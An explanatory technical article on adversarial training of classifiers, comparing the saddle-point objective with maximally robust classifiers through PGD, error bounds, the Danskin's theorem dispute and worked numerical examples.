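# What adversarial training optimises and whether it yields maximally robust classifiers

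## Classifiers, perturbations and two definitions of robustness

Adversarial training is a way of fitting a classifier so that small, deliberate changes to an input do not change the label it assigns. A classifier is a function, now usually a neural network, that takes an input such as a photograph and returns a label such as "cat". In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that networks with high accuracy on ordinary images misclassify images altered too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training computes such alterations during training and fits the network to the altered images. It minimises an average of losses over the training data. A stricter goal would be to protect every training point against the largest alteration possible, and it is not obvious that minimising the average loss achieves this.

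### Scores, margins and losses

With two labels, −1 and +1, a classifier computes a score φ(x) for each input x and predicts the label with the same sign. The margin, yφ(x), is the score multiplied by the true label y. It is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong. With more than two labels, the classifier outputs one score per label, and the margin is the true label's score minus the highest score among the other labels.

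The size of the margin also determines the classifier's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the label it predicts. Under the usual conversion, a margin of m gives the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + e^−m), so a margin of 3 corresponds to 95% and a margin of 0 to 50%.

Ideally, training would choose the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to minimise the number of errors. But networks are trained by gradient descent, which calculates how the objective responds to a tiny change in each weight, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the objective. This doesn't work when the objective is an error count. If a small change in the weights raises a training image's margin from −3 to −2.99, the image is still misclassified, so the count stays the same and its slope is zero. When a margin crosses zero, the count jumps and has no slope at that point. *Adversarial Training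 Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives this discontinuity as the reason for minimising a surrogate loss, a smooth function of the margin that replaces the error count.

The theory often uses two surrogate losses, the logistic loss log(1 + e^−m) and the exponential loss e^−m. Neural networks are usually trained with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. With two labels, cross-entropy equals the logistic loss.

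| Margin | Probability of the right label | Errors | Logistic loss | Exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.8% | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 1 | 3.05 | 20.1 |
| −6 | 0.2% | 1 | 6.00 | 403 |

Both losses keep falling as the margin grows and never reach zero, so raising a margin from 3 to 6 lowers the loss without correcting any error. Robey and colleagues explain that a surrogate should also never be smaller than the error count, so that a low average loss guarantees a low share of errors. The logistic loss meets this condition when divided by log 2, which raises its value at margin 0 to 1.

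### Perturbations, norms and budgets

A perturbation is a vector δ that an attacker adds to an input. Its size depends on a norm, which is a rule for measuring vectors, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed. Work on images mostly uses the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single coordinate. Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, so the common budget of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 lets the attacker shift each value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 3,072 such values, and the attacker may shift them all at once. A budget must be stated with its norm because the same perturbation can have a different size in each norm. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8 levels gives a perturbation of size 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, 1.74 in the ℓ2 norm (ordinary Euclidean length) and 96 in the ℓ1 norm (the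 sum of the absolute changes).

The norm is a rough substitute for whether a person would notice the change, and large budgets defeat that purpose. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no classifier could label the result.

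The natural measure of safety for a single input is its distance to the boundary, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, calls this distance pointwise robustness. Robust error at a given budget is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong under at least one perturbation within that budget, including inputs it already gets wrong without any perturbation.

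Distance and margin are easy to confuse, but scaling the score changes only the margin. The linear score φ(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ gives the input (1, 1), with label +1, a margin of 2. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 lowers the margin most by decreasing x₁ and increasing x₂ by 0.25 each, which reduces it to 1. In general, a budget of ε can lower a linear score's margin by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 4 here, so the distance to the boundary is 2/4 = 0.5. Multiplying both weights by ten raises the margin to 20 and brings the confidence close to certainty, but the distance is still 0.5 because the boundary has not moved.

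### The saddle-point objective

Adversarial training tries to solve this problem, in which θ stands for the weights, ζ for the surrogate loss and n for the number of training points:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\zeta\big(y_i\,\varphi_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)$$

The maximum is the largest loss that any perturbation within the budget causes at one training point, called the worst-case loss. Each point has its own worst perturbation. Averaging the n worst-case losses gives a single number for the classifier, and the goal of the minimisation is to find the weights that make this number as small as possible. Finding the maximum at one point, the inner maximisation, is the attacker's half of the problem.

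Suppose the linear example has a second training point, (−1, 0.5) with label −1, whose margin is 3.5. Under the budget of 0.25, the worst-case margins are 1 and 2.5, and the worst-case logistic losses are 0.31 and 0.08. The objective is the average of these losses, 0.20. The robust error is zero because both worst-case margins are positive.

Adversarial training requires choosing ε before training starts. At ε = 0, the problem is ordinary training. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) observe in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* that when ε is large enough, every possible input is within reach of every training point, and the best a classifier can do is return the more frequent label everywhere.

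Replacing ζ with the error count turns the objective into the robust error itself, which Robey and colleagues treat as the real target. Gradient methods cannot minimise it, for the reason already given, and there is little hope of finding another general method that can. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) proves that finding the classifier with the best robust accuracy at a given budget is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. The proof turns any graph into a set of data points. The best robust classifier for those points would reveal the largest set of vertices that all lie at least three links apart, and finding that set was already known to be hard.

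In *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) trained networks on the min-max form, with a sum in place of the average, and remarked that the perturbation budget needs tuning. Two years later, Mądry and colleagues made the min-max form the central object. They traced it to Abraham Wald's 1945 work in statistics and proposed that a small min-max value amounts to a security guarantee.

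### Projected gradient descent and the alternating algorithm

For a linear classifier a formula gives the worst perturbation. For a neural network there is none, and one has to search. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in spite of its name climbs the loss (the descent is on the loss with its sign reversed). It starts from a random point within the budget around the input x and repeats one update:

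$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(x^{t}))\big)$$

The gradient is taken with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. The update uses only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient and moves every coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. If the result lies outside the budget, the projection Π moves it to the nearest permitted point, which under the ℓ∞ norm means clipping each coordinate. For example, a colour value of 100 under a budget of 8 levels may range from 92 to 108. If it starts at a randomly chosen 103 and the gradient stays positive, steps of 2 take it to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection clips to 108.

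On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels and seven steps of size 2 during training. Four steps can move a coordinate from the middle of its range to the edge, and seven can move it 14 of the 16 levels from one edge to the other, so a bad random start does little harm. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε from the unaltered input. PGD is a much stronger attack, but it finds a damaging perturbation without proving that no worse one exists.

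One round of adversarial training then goes as follows.

1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each input separately.
3. Hold the perturbed inputs fixed, compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights one step downhill.
4. Discard the perturbations and draw the next batch.

With seven PGD steps, each update of the weights takes eight gradient computations where ordinary training takes one.

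The third step treats the perturbations as constants, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this under certain conditions. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights and a single perturbation attains the maximum, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that perturbation. Huang and colleagues proved a similar statement that holds for almost all weights. Neither result quite covers practice. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that common network components have kinks, where the loss is not smooth, and that PGD finds only local maxima. They support the method with experiments in which the loss on perturbed inputs fell steadily during training. Zhang (2025) still teaches the method in the same two halves in *Adversarial Robustness*, a university lecture.

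### The maximally robust classifier

The stricter goal comes from robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics concerned with decisions that must remain valid despite errors in the data. In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) begin with a planning problem of 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. When the uncertain coefficients in one constraint vary by 0.1%, the solution from standard software can miss the required value by 450%. They therefore accept a solution only if it satisfies every constraint for every version of the data within a stated set. On the library of test problems from which the example comes, this requirement worsened the objective by less than 1% at the same level of uncertainty.

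They contrast it with guarantees that hold only with high probability. They argue that such a guarantee may satisfy someone who plays a lottery every week for years but means much less to a saver whose pension depends on a single draw.

Faghri and colleagues apply the idea to classification. The constraints are now that the classifier gets each training point right under each permitted perturbation. The budget is no longer an input to the problem, because it has become the thing to maximise. Over a class Φ of classifiers, a maximally robust classifier is a solution of

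$$\arg\max_{\varphi\in\Phi}\;\big\{\,\varepsilon \;:\; y_i\,\varphi(x_i+\delta)>0\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\,\big\}$$

The largest ε that any classifier in the class can reach is the maximal budget.

Points on a line make this concrete. Put a point with label −1 at 0 and one with label +1 at 4, and allow only classifiers that predict +1 to the right of some threshold. A threshold at 1 leaves the first point a distance of 1. A threshold at 2 gives both points a distance of 2, and no other does as well, so the maximal budget is 2. (Strictly, a perturbation of exactly 2 lands on the boundary, where the score is zero, so the maximum is a limit that budgets approach from below.)

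If we add a third point at 6 with label −1, no single threshold classifies all three points correctly, so the class of single-threshold classifiers has no maximally robust classifier. If we allow a second threshold, beyond which the prediction returns to −1, a maximally robust classifier exists again. The second threshold must be at 5, the maximal budget is 1, and the first threshold can be anywhere from 1 to 3. The maximal budget therefore depends on the class as well as the data, and several classifiers may achieve it.

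The main restriction is that the class of classifiers must be able to separate the data. Faghri and colleagues consider this mild for deep networks, which are usually large enough to fit their whole training set. They also define a version without this restriction, which maximises ε while keeping the average worst-case loss below a tolerance ξ. They leave it aside because ξ must be chosen arbitrarily and the definition again depends on an average loss.

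| | Saddle-point objective | Maximally robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | Chosen before training | Maximised |
| Training points | Averaged together | Each one must be right |
| Surrogate loss | Part of the definition | Plays no role |
| Data | Any | Separable by some classifier in the class |

The two definitions can pick different classifiers if the budget is set badly. At a budget of 1, for the two points at 0 and 4, every threshold strictly between 1 and 3 has zero robust error, but only the threshold at 2 is maximally robust. Faghri and colleagues argue that a minimiser of the saddle-point objective may fail to be maximally robust even if the trainer knows the maximal budget and sets ε to it.

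## The view that a small worst-case loss is a security guarantee

Mądry and colleagues wanted a guarantee at a budget fixed in advance, not the maximal budget. By 2017 researchers had proposed several defences against altered images, such as detectors that flag suspicious inputs, and had already broken some of them. A defence that withstood one attack might fail against the next, and nobody could say which attacks it would stop. Mądry and colleagues therefore reversed the usual order of work and chose a training method last. They first fixed the set of perturbations open to the attacker, then stated what a network should guarantee against all of them.

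The saddle-point objective expresses a security guarantee because its inner maximum covers every permitted perturbation, however an attacker might find it. If the worst-case loss at an input is small enough, no permitted perturbation changes the predicted label. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" therefore describes a network whose objective is close to zero as "perfectly robust to attacks specified by our attack model".

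The objective also puts earlier work into one framework. The fast gradient sign method and PGD both approximate the inner maximisation, and training on single-step examples amounts to solving the saddle-point problem with a linear approximation of the loss.

The guarantee is useful only if training can reach a small worst-case loss. The attacker's half of the problem has many local maxima, so PGD might miss the worst perturbation. The network must also be flexible enough to keep its decision boundary away from every perturbed input. Mądry and colleagues investigated both difficulties experimentally.

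### How close PGD comes to the worst perturbation

They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They ran PGD 20 times on the same image, each time from a random start, and the loss levelled off at similar values after a few steps. For five images from each collection, they then ran PGD from 100,000 random starts. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and were much lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones.

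The runs ended at different perturbations, about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the loss dipped along the line between any two of them. The inner problem therefore has many separate maxima of nearly equal height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attacker who relies on gradients of the loss will do much better than PGD. They compared this to security guarantees in cryptography, which cover only attackers with limited computing time.

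They conceded that an isolated maximum with much higher loss could exist. Repeated starts are weak evidence against it, because they all use the same method and may fail for the same reason. Something like this happened with their own MNIST network, which they had trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. Under PGD it also seemed to withstand ℓ2 perturbations of size 4.5, which are large enough to change the digit a person would read. An attack that uses only the network's decisions, not its gradients, showed it was far weaker. The likely cause was in the first layer, where training had left only 3 of 32 filters in use, each comparing a pixel's brightness with a threshold. Below the threshold the filter's output is constant, so its gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction for changing the pixel.

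### Network size and the 2017 results

For a given set of perturbations, the lowest value of the objective that training can reach depends on the network. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a very small network and kept doubling its size. PGD training of the smallest networks produced classifiers that gave every image the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. The value of the objective fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, the value after PGD training was 1.11 for a standard design and 0.0218 for a version ten times as wide.

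Their main MNIST network had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. They trained it with 40 PGD steps and a budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10 they used the wide network, with the seven steps and budget of 8 levels described earlier. The table gives accuracy on test images not used in training.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
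| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD run on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

Networks trained in the ordinary way did much worse under attack. The MNIST network scored 99.2% on unaltered digits but 6.4% against the fast gradient sign method. The wide CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on unaltered photographs but 3.5% against 20 steps of PGD.

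As far as Mądry and colleagues knew, nobody had reached such accuracy against so broad a set of attacks before. They released the code and invited others to attack the networks. They called the CIFAR-10 robustness "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to improve it. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker's budget went slightly above 0.3, perhaps because training had tuned the first layer's thresholds to exactly that value.

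### What a non-zero value guarantees

The objective never quite reaches zero in practice, so the strength of the guarantee depends on what a small positive value implies about errors. Suppose some permitted perturbation makes the network prefer a wrong label. That label then has at least as much probability as the right one, so the right label has at most 1/2. Its cross-entropy is therefore at least −ln(1/2) = ln 2, or about 0.693. Every other point costs at least zero. If V is the average worst-case loss and r is the robust error, then V is at least r times ln 2, and so

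$$r\;\le\;\frac{V}{\ln 2}$$

With a worst-case loss of 0.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), up to 0.3/0.693, or 43%, of the points may fail. At 0.693 or above, the bound doesn't rule out failure at every point.

Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, prove that the bound is tight, meaning that no better one holds without further assumptions. Suppose an attacker can push 43% of the points just onto the boundary, where the loss is 0.693, while the rest have worst-case losses near zero. The average worst-case loss is then 0.3. A network that gives the right label a probability of 74% under the worst perturbation of every point has the same average but makes no errors, so the average alone cannot distinguish the two networks.

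To rule out even one failure among n training points, V must be below (ln 2)/n. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that means an average below about 0.000014. If the loss were the same at every image, the network would have to give the right label a probability of 99.9986% under the worst perturbation, which corresponds to a margin of 11.2 with two labels. Checking each point separately is much less demanding, because any point whose own worst-case loss is below 0.693 is safe, but the individual losses can't be recovered from the average.

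The same reasoning applies to a whole population instead of a training set. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, compares a classifier's excess error and excess loss, which are the amounts by which its error and average loss exceed their lowest possible values. If some classifier makes no errors on the population, the excess error is at most the excess loss divided by the loss at margin zero (ln 2 for the logistic loss). Her proof carries over directly to attacks when some classifier has zero robust error, in which case both lowest values are zero. She proves separate bounds for other populations.

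### Two conditions

The bound requires the true maximum loss at every point. PGD only finds a loss that the attacker can achieve, so its average may be lower than V, and an average below V does not bound the number of errors. In an extreme example, Mądry and colleagues trained the wide CIFAR-10 network with the single-step fast gradient sign method, and the average loss on the training attacks fell to 0.00557. If those attacks had been the worst possible, at most 0.8% of the training images could have been misclassified. On test images, the network's accuracy was 95.1% against the same single-step attack and 0.0% against PGD.

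PGD training has the same weakness to a lesser degree. In the MNIST results above, a longer search with 20 restarts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%, so the shorter search had missed some successful perturbations. Mianjy and Arora prove in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* that the PGD attack converges for two-layer networks if the attacker maximises a different loss. Other methods give a proven upper limit on the inner maximum, and that limit can safely replace V in the bound.

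The bound also applies only to the points in the average. With PGD training, the wide CIFAR-10 network reached an average training loss of 0.0218 under attack, so the seven-step attack can have fooled it on at most 3.1% of its training images, or about 1,570 of 50,000. On test images, the same attack left it with 50.0% accuracy. By the same bound, its average loss under attack on those images was at least 0.35, about sixteen times the training value. Mądry and colleagues define their objective as an average over the whole population, but training can only minimise it over a sample, and here the very small loss on the sample did not carry over to new images.

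### Confident and hesitant errors

Wu and colleagues show that the objective limits confident errors more tightly than less confident ones. If a perturbation gives a wrong label a probability of at least p, the right label has a probability of at most 1 − p, so the loss is at least −ln(1 − p). The share of points where such a perturbation exists is therefore at most V/(−ln(1 − p)), where V is the value of the objective. The limits for V = 0.3 are as follows.

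| Probability of the wrong label | Smallest possible loss | Largest share of points |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 0.69 | 43% |
| At least 90% | 2.30 | 13% |
| At least 99% | 4.61 | 6.5% |

A moderately low worst-case loss can thus rule out most confident errors while allowing many low-confidence ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that an adversarially trained network's confidence should help separate right predictions from wrong ones, even when training has solved the optimisation problem only moderately well.

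They tested this on the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had released. For 300 random test images, they searched for perturbations within a budget of about 0.03 (8 levels) that made the network assign a wrong label with at least 90% confidence. They found such a perturbation for 26 images, compared with 277 for an ordinary network. The search can miss perturbations, so 26 is a minimum.

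In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 test images that the network classified correctly and rejected any input for which its confidence was below 90%. They used PGD to search for the most confident wrong prediction, with ten starts and 100 steps.

| Budget | Successful attacks without rejection | Successful attacks with rejection | Unaltered images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 86.7% |
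| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 89.6% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 90.0% |

At the smallest budget, rejection stops four attacks in five, but it stops very few at 0.03, the budget the network was trained for. This is consistent with the bound. If 29.7% of the images are open to errors with at least 90% confidence, the average worst-case loss over all the images must be at least 0.297 × 2.30, or 0.68, and a value that high guarantees almost nothing. Wu and colleagues suggest that gradient search may explore only a small part of the region within 0.03 of an image. They also doubt that training should enforce the label throughout that region, since shifting every colour value by 0.03 can add something close to random noise. They would enforce it in a smaller neighbourhood, of about 0.01, and encourage low confidence outside.

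### The dispute over Danskin's theorem

Another criticism is that a training update may not lower the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues hold the perturbations fixed during each update, and they justify this with a corollary of Danskin's theorem. According to the corollary, if the gradient at any worst perturbation is non-zero, a small step of the weights against it lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, show with a counterexample that the corollary is false.

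The theorem is correct. It gives the rate at which the worst-case loss changes when the weights move in a given direction. Each worst perturbation has its own gradient and so its own rate, and the worst-case loss changes at the largest of these rates. The corollary holds when there is only one worst perturbation, but it can fail when several tie. The published proof takes the gradient at one of the tied perturbations and correctly shows that the worst-case loss rises in that direction. It then infers that the loss falls in the opposite direction, but the worst-case loss can have a kink where perturbations tie, so it can rise in both directions.

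Volkan Cevher, who worked with Latorre and with Robey and colleagues, gives a minimal example in a lecture. The loss is θδ, where θ is a single weight and δ is a perturbation between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives the same loss. With δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, so a training step makes θ negative and raises the worst-case loss, however small the step.

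In that case θ was already at its best value, so the problem does little harm. A slightly larger example shows the problem at a point where improvement is possible. Suppose that perturbations A and B both cause a loss of 1, and that the gradients with respect to two weights are (2, 1) under A and (−1, 1) under B. PGD happens to return A, and training subtracts 0.1 times A's gradient from the weights.

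| | Loss under A | Loss under B | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After a step against A's gradient | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| After a step against a mixture of both gradients | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The mixture is one third of A's gradient and two thirds of B's, which gives (0, 1). Latorre and colleagues propose a method of this kind, called Danskin's Descent Direction. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as collecting several adversarial examples for an input and finding the weighted combination of their gradients that best approximates the direction of steepest descent.

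Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties cause the same problem with steps of ordinary size. If B's loss had started at 0.99, it would still have ended at 1.09. Near-ties also seem to be common, since Mądry and colleagues found many distant maxima of almost equal height. That finding supports their trust in PGD but makes a single worst perturbation less plausible.

Later steps can undo this damage, however. In the example, PGD would return B in the next round, and a step of the same kind against B's gradient would bring the losses to 0.6 and 0.9. The two ordinary steps together would lower the worst-case loss from 1 to 0.9, which the mixed step did in one. This is consistent with the steady fall in loss during Mądry and colleagues' training runs.

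An inexact attack is a separate problem. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that a more general version of Danskin's theorem covers networks with kinks but still needs at least one true maximiser. It adds that a perturbation that is not a maximiser can produce a zero gradient and halt training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact attack, but reports good results in practice against the kind of perturbation used in training.

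The experiments of Latorre and colleagues give only modest evidence that the criticism matters in practice. On CIFAR-10, their method raised robustness faster than PGD early in training, for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a common step that rescales values inside a network). PGD training still worked better for networks with kinked activations and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, still count adversarial training among the most effective ways to make networks robust. The criticism does not affect the bound on errors, which holds for whatever weights training ends with.

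## The view that averaging the loss lets training give up single points

With n training points, an average worst-case loss rules out every error only if it is below (ln 2)/n. Faghri and colleagues argue that above this value, training may favour a classifier that makes an error. The objective adds up losses, so small reductions at many points can outweigh a large loss at one. The classifier with the lowest average loss may therefore fail on a point that another classifier in the same class would classify robustly.

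### Two classifiers with the same average loss

Suppose the trainer knows the maximal budget and uses it, and suppose no classifier brings the saddle-point objective to zero. Faghri and colleagues compare two classifiers. An all-correct classifier gets every point right under attack, but its worst-case margins are all small, between zero and some number c₁. A one-error classifier gets one point wrong and has worst-case margins above a larger number c₂ everywhere else. With n points and a surrogate loss ζ, the all-correct classifier has a total loss of at least nζ(c₁), and the correct points of the one-error classifier cost at most (n − 1)ζ(c₂). The one-error classifier does no worse on the objective as long as the loss at its failed point is at most

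$$n\,\zeta(c_1)-(n-1)\,\zeta(c_2)$$

The argument works only if "worst-case margin" means the smallest margin over all permitted perturbations. The published version has a maximum instead, so the "all-correct" classifier would have to be right only under the perturbation that helps it most.

On ten points with the logistic loss, a classifier whose worst-case margin is 0.1 on every point has a total loss of 6.44. A second classifier with a worst-case margin of 3 on nine of the points has a total loss of only 0.44 on those nine. The two classifiers tie if the second has a loss of 6.0 on the tenth point, which corresponds to a probability of 0.25% for the right label. If its margin there is −3 instead, its total loss is 3.49, so minimising the average selects it over the classifier that gets all ten points right.

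Such trades become easier with more points. If the other margins can be as large as we like, a classifier that gets one of ten points wrong can have the same average loss as one that gets all ten right, each with a worst-case margin of 2.6. With 50,000 points, a classifier with one error can match the average loss of one that gets every point right with a worst-case margin of 11.2.

The argument has a gap. If scores vary continuously with the input, no all-correct classifier exists at exactly the maximal budget, because its margins would still be positive under a slightly larger budget, and the budget would not be maximal. All-correct classifiers exist just below the maximum, but if the class lets us multiply their scores by any factor, we can bring all their worst-case losses as close to zero as we like. This contradicts the assumption that the objective stays above zero. The comparison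 therefore works as stated only if something limits the size of the scores.

### Ten points on a line

A small example shows when training on the average loss gives up a point. It has one negative point at 0 and nine positive points at 1. The score is w(x − b), where b is the threshold and w > 0 is the slope. The maximally robust threshold is b = 0.5, and the maximal budget is 0.5.

Under a budget of ε, the attacker moves the negative point up to ε and the positive points down to 1 − ε. The saddle-point objective is

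$$\frac{1}{10}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-w(b-\varepsilon)}\big)+9\log\big(1+e^{-w(1-\varepsilon-b)}\big)\Big]$$

With ε = 0.4 and w held at 1, all ten worst-case margins are 0.1 at b = 0.5, and the average loss is 0.644. Moving the threshold left lowers nine losses and raises one. The logistic loss changes with the margin at a rate equal to the probability of the wrong label, so the average loss is lowest where that probability is nine times as large at the negative point as at each positive point. This happens at b = −1.62, where the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.098. The average loss is then 0.307, less than half what it was at b = 0.5. But the negative point is now on the wrong side of the threshold, so the classifier mislabels it even without an attack.

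Larger slopes change the result. The table keeps ε at 0.4 and gives the best threshold for each slope.

| Slope w | Best threshold b | Worst-case margin, negative point | Worst-case margin, positive points | Average loss | Average loss at b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.62 | −2.02 | 2.22 | 0.307 | 0.644 |
| 5 | 0.13 | −1.34 | 2.34 | 0.240 | 0.474 |
| 10 | 0.34 | −0.57 | 2.57 | 0.168 | 0.313 |
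| 14.2 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 2.83 | 0.121 | 0.217 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 3.28 | 0.073 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 0.48 | 3.89 | 6.11 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

At a slope of 5, the classifier gets the negative point right without an attack but wrong under one. The minimiser protects all ten points only when the slope w exceeds 14.2. With the threshold at 0.4, the attacker can push the negative point exactly onto the boundary, where the wrong label has a probability of 1/2. Moving the threshold further right lowers the average loss only if the wrong label's probability at each positive point under attack is below 1/18, which means a margin above ln 17. That margin is 0.2w, so w must exceed 5 ln 17, or 14.2.

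For a general budget ε, the condition is w > ln 17/(1 − 2ε), so w must exceed 2.8 in ordinary training, 14.2 at a budget of 0.4 and 142 at 0.49. Averaging can therefore lead ordinary training to give up a point too, but an attack makes this more likely because it narrows the gap between the two classes from 1 to 1 − 2ε. In practice the scale of the scores is limited, because training stops after a finite number of steps and often penalises large weights.

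A classifier can protect all ten points at a budget of 0.4 and still not be maximally robust. With w = 20, the negative point is 0.44 from the boundary instead of 0.5, and this distance approaches 0.5 only as w grows without limit.

### Training at the maximal budget

At ε = 0.5 no slope is large enough, because the attacker can move all ten points to x = 0.5. The objective then depends only on the score there. The best score is ln 9, which gives the positive label a probability of 90%, its share of the data. The average loss is then 0.325. Every pair of w and b with w(0.5 − b) = ln 9 gives this loss, including these three.

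| Slope w | Threshold b | Prediction for the negative point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | −2.00 | Wrong without an attack |
| 4.4 | 0.00 | On the boundary without an attack |
| 100 | 0.478 | Right under any perturbation smaller than 0.478 |

The classifier with slope 100 is nearly maximally robust and the one with slope 0.88 is useless on the negative point, but they have the same objective value. The threshold b = 0.5 gives a higher average loss than any of them, 0.693 at every slope.

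The algorithm determines which of the tied classifiers training reaches. If the score is wx + c, gradient descent adjusts the slope w and the intercept c. At this budget the objective depends only on 0.5w + c, so each step changes w by half as much as c. If both start near zero and the steps are small, training stops near w = 0.88 and c = 1.76, which puts the threshold at −2. The classifier then labels every input above −2 positive, even though the trainer supplied the correct maximal budget and training found a minimum.

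Class sizes also affect the best threshold. With five points at 0 and five at 1, it is 0.5 at every slope. But equal classes do not always prevent the problem. If four of the five negative points are moved to −10 and the last stays at 0, the best threshold for ε = 0.4 and w = 1 is −1.04, and the classifier again gets the negative point at 0 wrong. Moving the threshold hardly changes the losses of the four distant points, so its best position depends almost entirely on the five positive points and the one negative point at 0.

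### One error as a vulnerability

Faghri and colleagues object to giving up points because, from a security perspective, "even a single inaccurate prediction is a vulnerability". An attacker who can choose the input will choose the point that fails, which makes a robust error of 10% less tolerable than it would be if attacks fell on inputs at random. *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?* (2020) similarly criticises adversarial training for assuming a uniform attack on all data points, although a real attacker may also choose which points to attack. In the ten-point example, if "positive" meant a harmless file and "negative" meant malware, the classifier would give up the only piece of malware.

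The security argument is limited because, as Faghri and colleagues acknowledge, their constraints ensure correct predictions only near the training data. An attacker will usually alter a new input, and a classifier that is robust around every training point may still misclassify it.

They also complain that the trainer must know ε. Anyone who doesn't know the maximal budget has to train several models at different budgets and compare them, and each run already takes a lot of compute. Guessing too high can ruin the classifier. In the ten-point example, any budget above 0.5 leads to a slope of zero and a probability of 90% for the positive label at every input. Their experiments with linear models give this complaint some support, because adversarial training found the maximally robust classifier only when given the right budget.

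Maximising ε removes the guess, and it also removes the trade-off between accuracy on unaltered training points and robustness, because every point must be right. Faghri (2022), in *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*, presents this as the main attraction of the approach. The version with slack, meant for data that the class cannot separate, allows an average worst-case loss of up to ξ:

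$$\arg\max_{\varphi\in\Phi}\;\Big\{\,\varepsilon \;:\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\zeta\big(y_i\,\varphi(x_i+\delta)\big)\le\xi\,\Big\}$$

Slack brings the trade-off back, because a classifier can now reach a larger budget by giving up points. With the slope w fixed at 1 and a tolerance of 0.307, the solution in the ten-point example has a budget of 0.4 and a threshold of −1.62, which is the same classifier that adversarial training produced. With a tolerance of 0.33 and w free to vary, a classifier that gives every input a 90% probability of being positive satisfies the condition at every budget, so there is no largest budget.

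Faghri and colleagues also mention that, for a linear classifier with the hinge loss, adversarial training is harder to solve than training with an ordinary penalty on the weights. The hinge loss is 1 minus the margin, or zero if that is negative. The difficulty arises because the attack adds ε times a norm of the weights inside the hinge, whereas an ordinary penalty is added outside the loss.

### Noisy labels

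Giving up a point can be right, because real training sets contain wrong labels. Suppose someone adds an eleventh point to the example, at 1, and labels it negative by mistake. No classifier can match all eleven labels, so no maximally robust classifier exists. Minimising the average loss at a budget of 0.1 gives a slope of about 3.9 and a threshold of 0.41. This classifier protects all ten correctly labelled points and gives up the mislabelled one.

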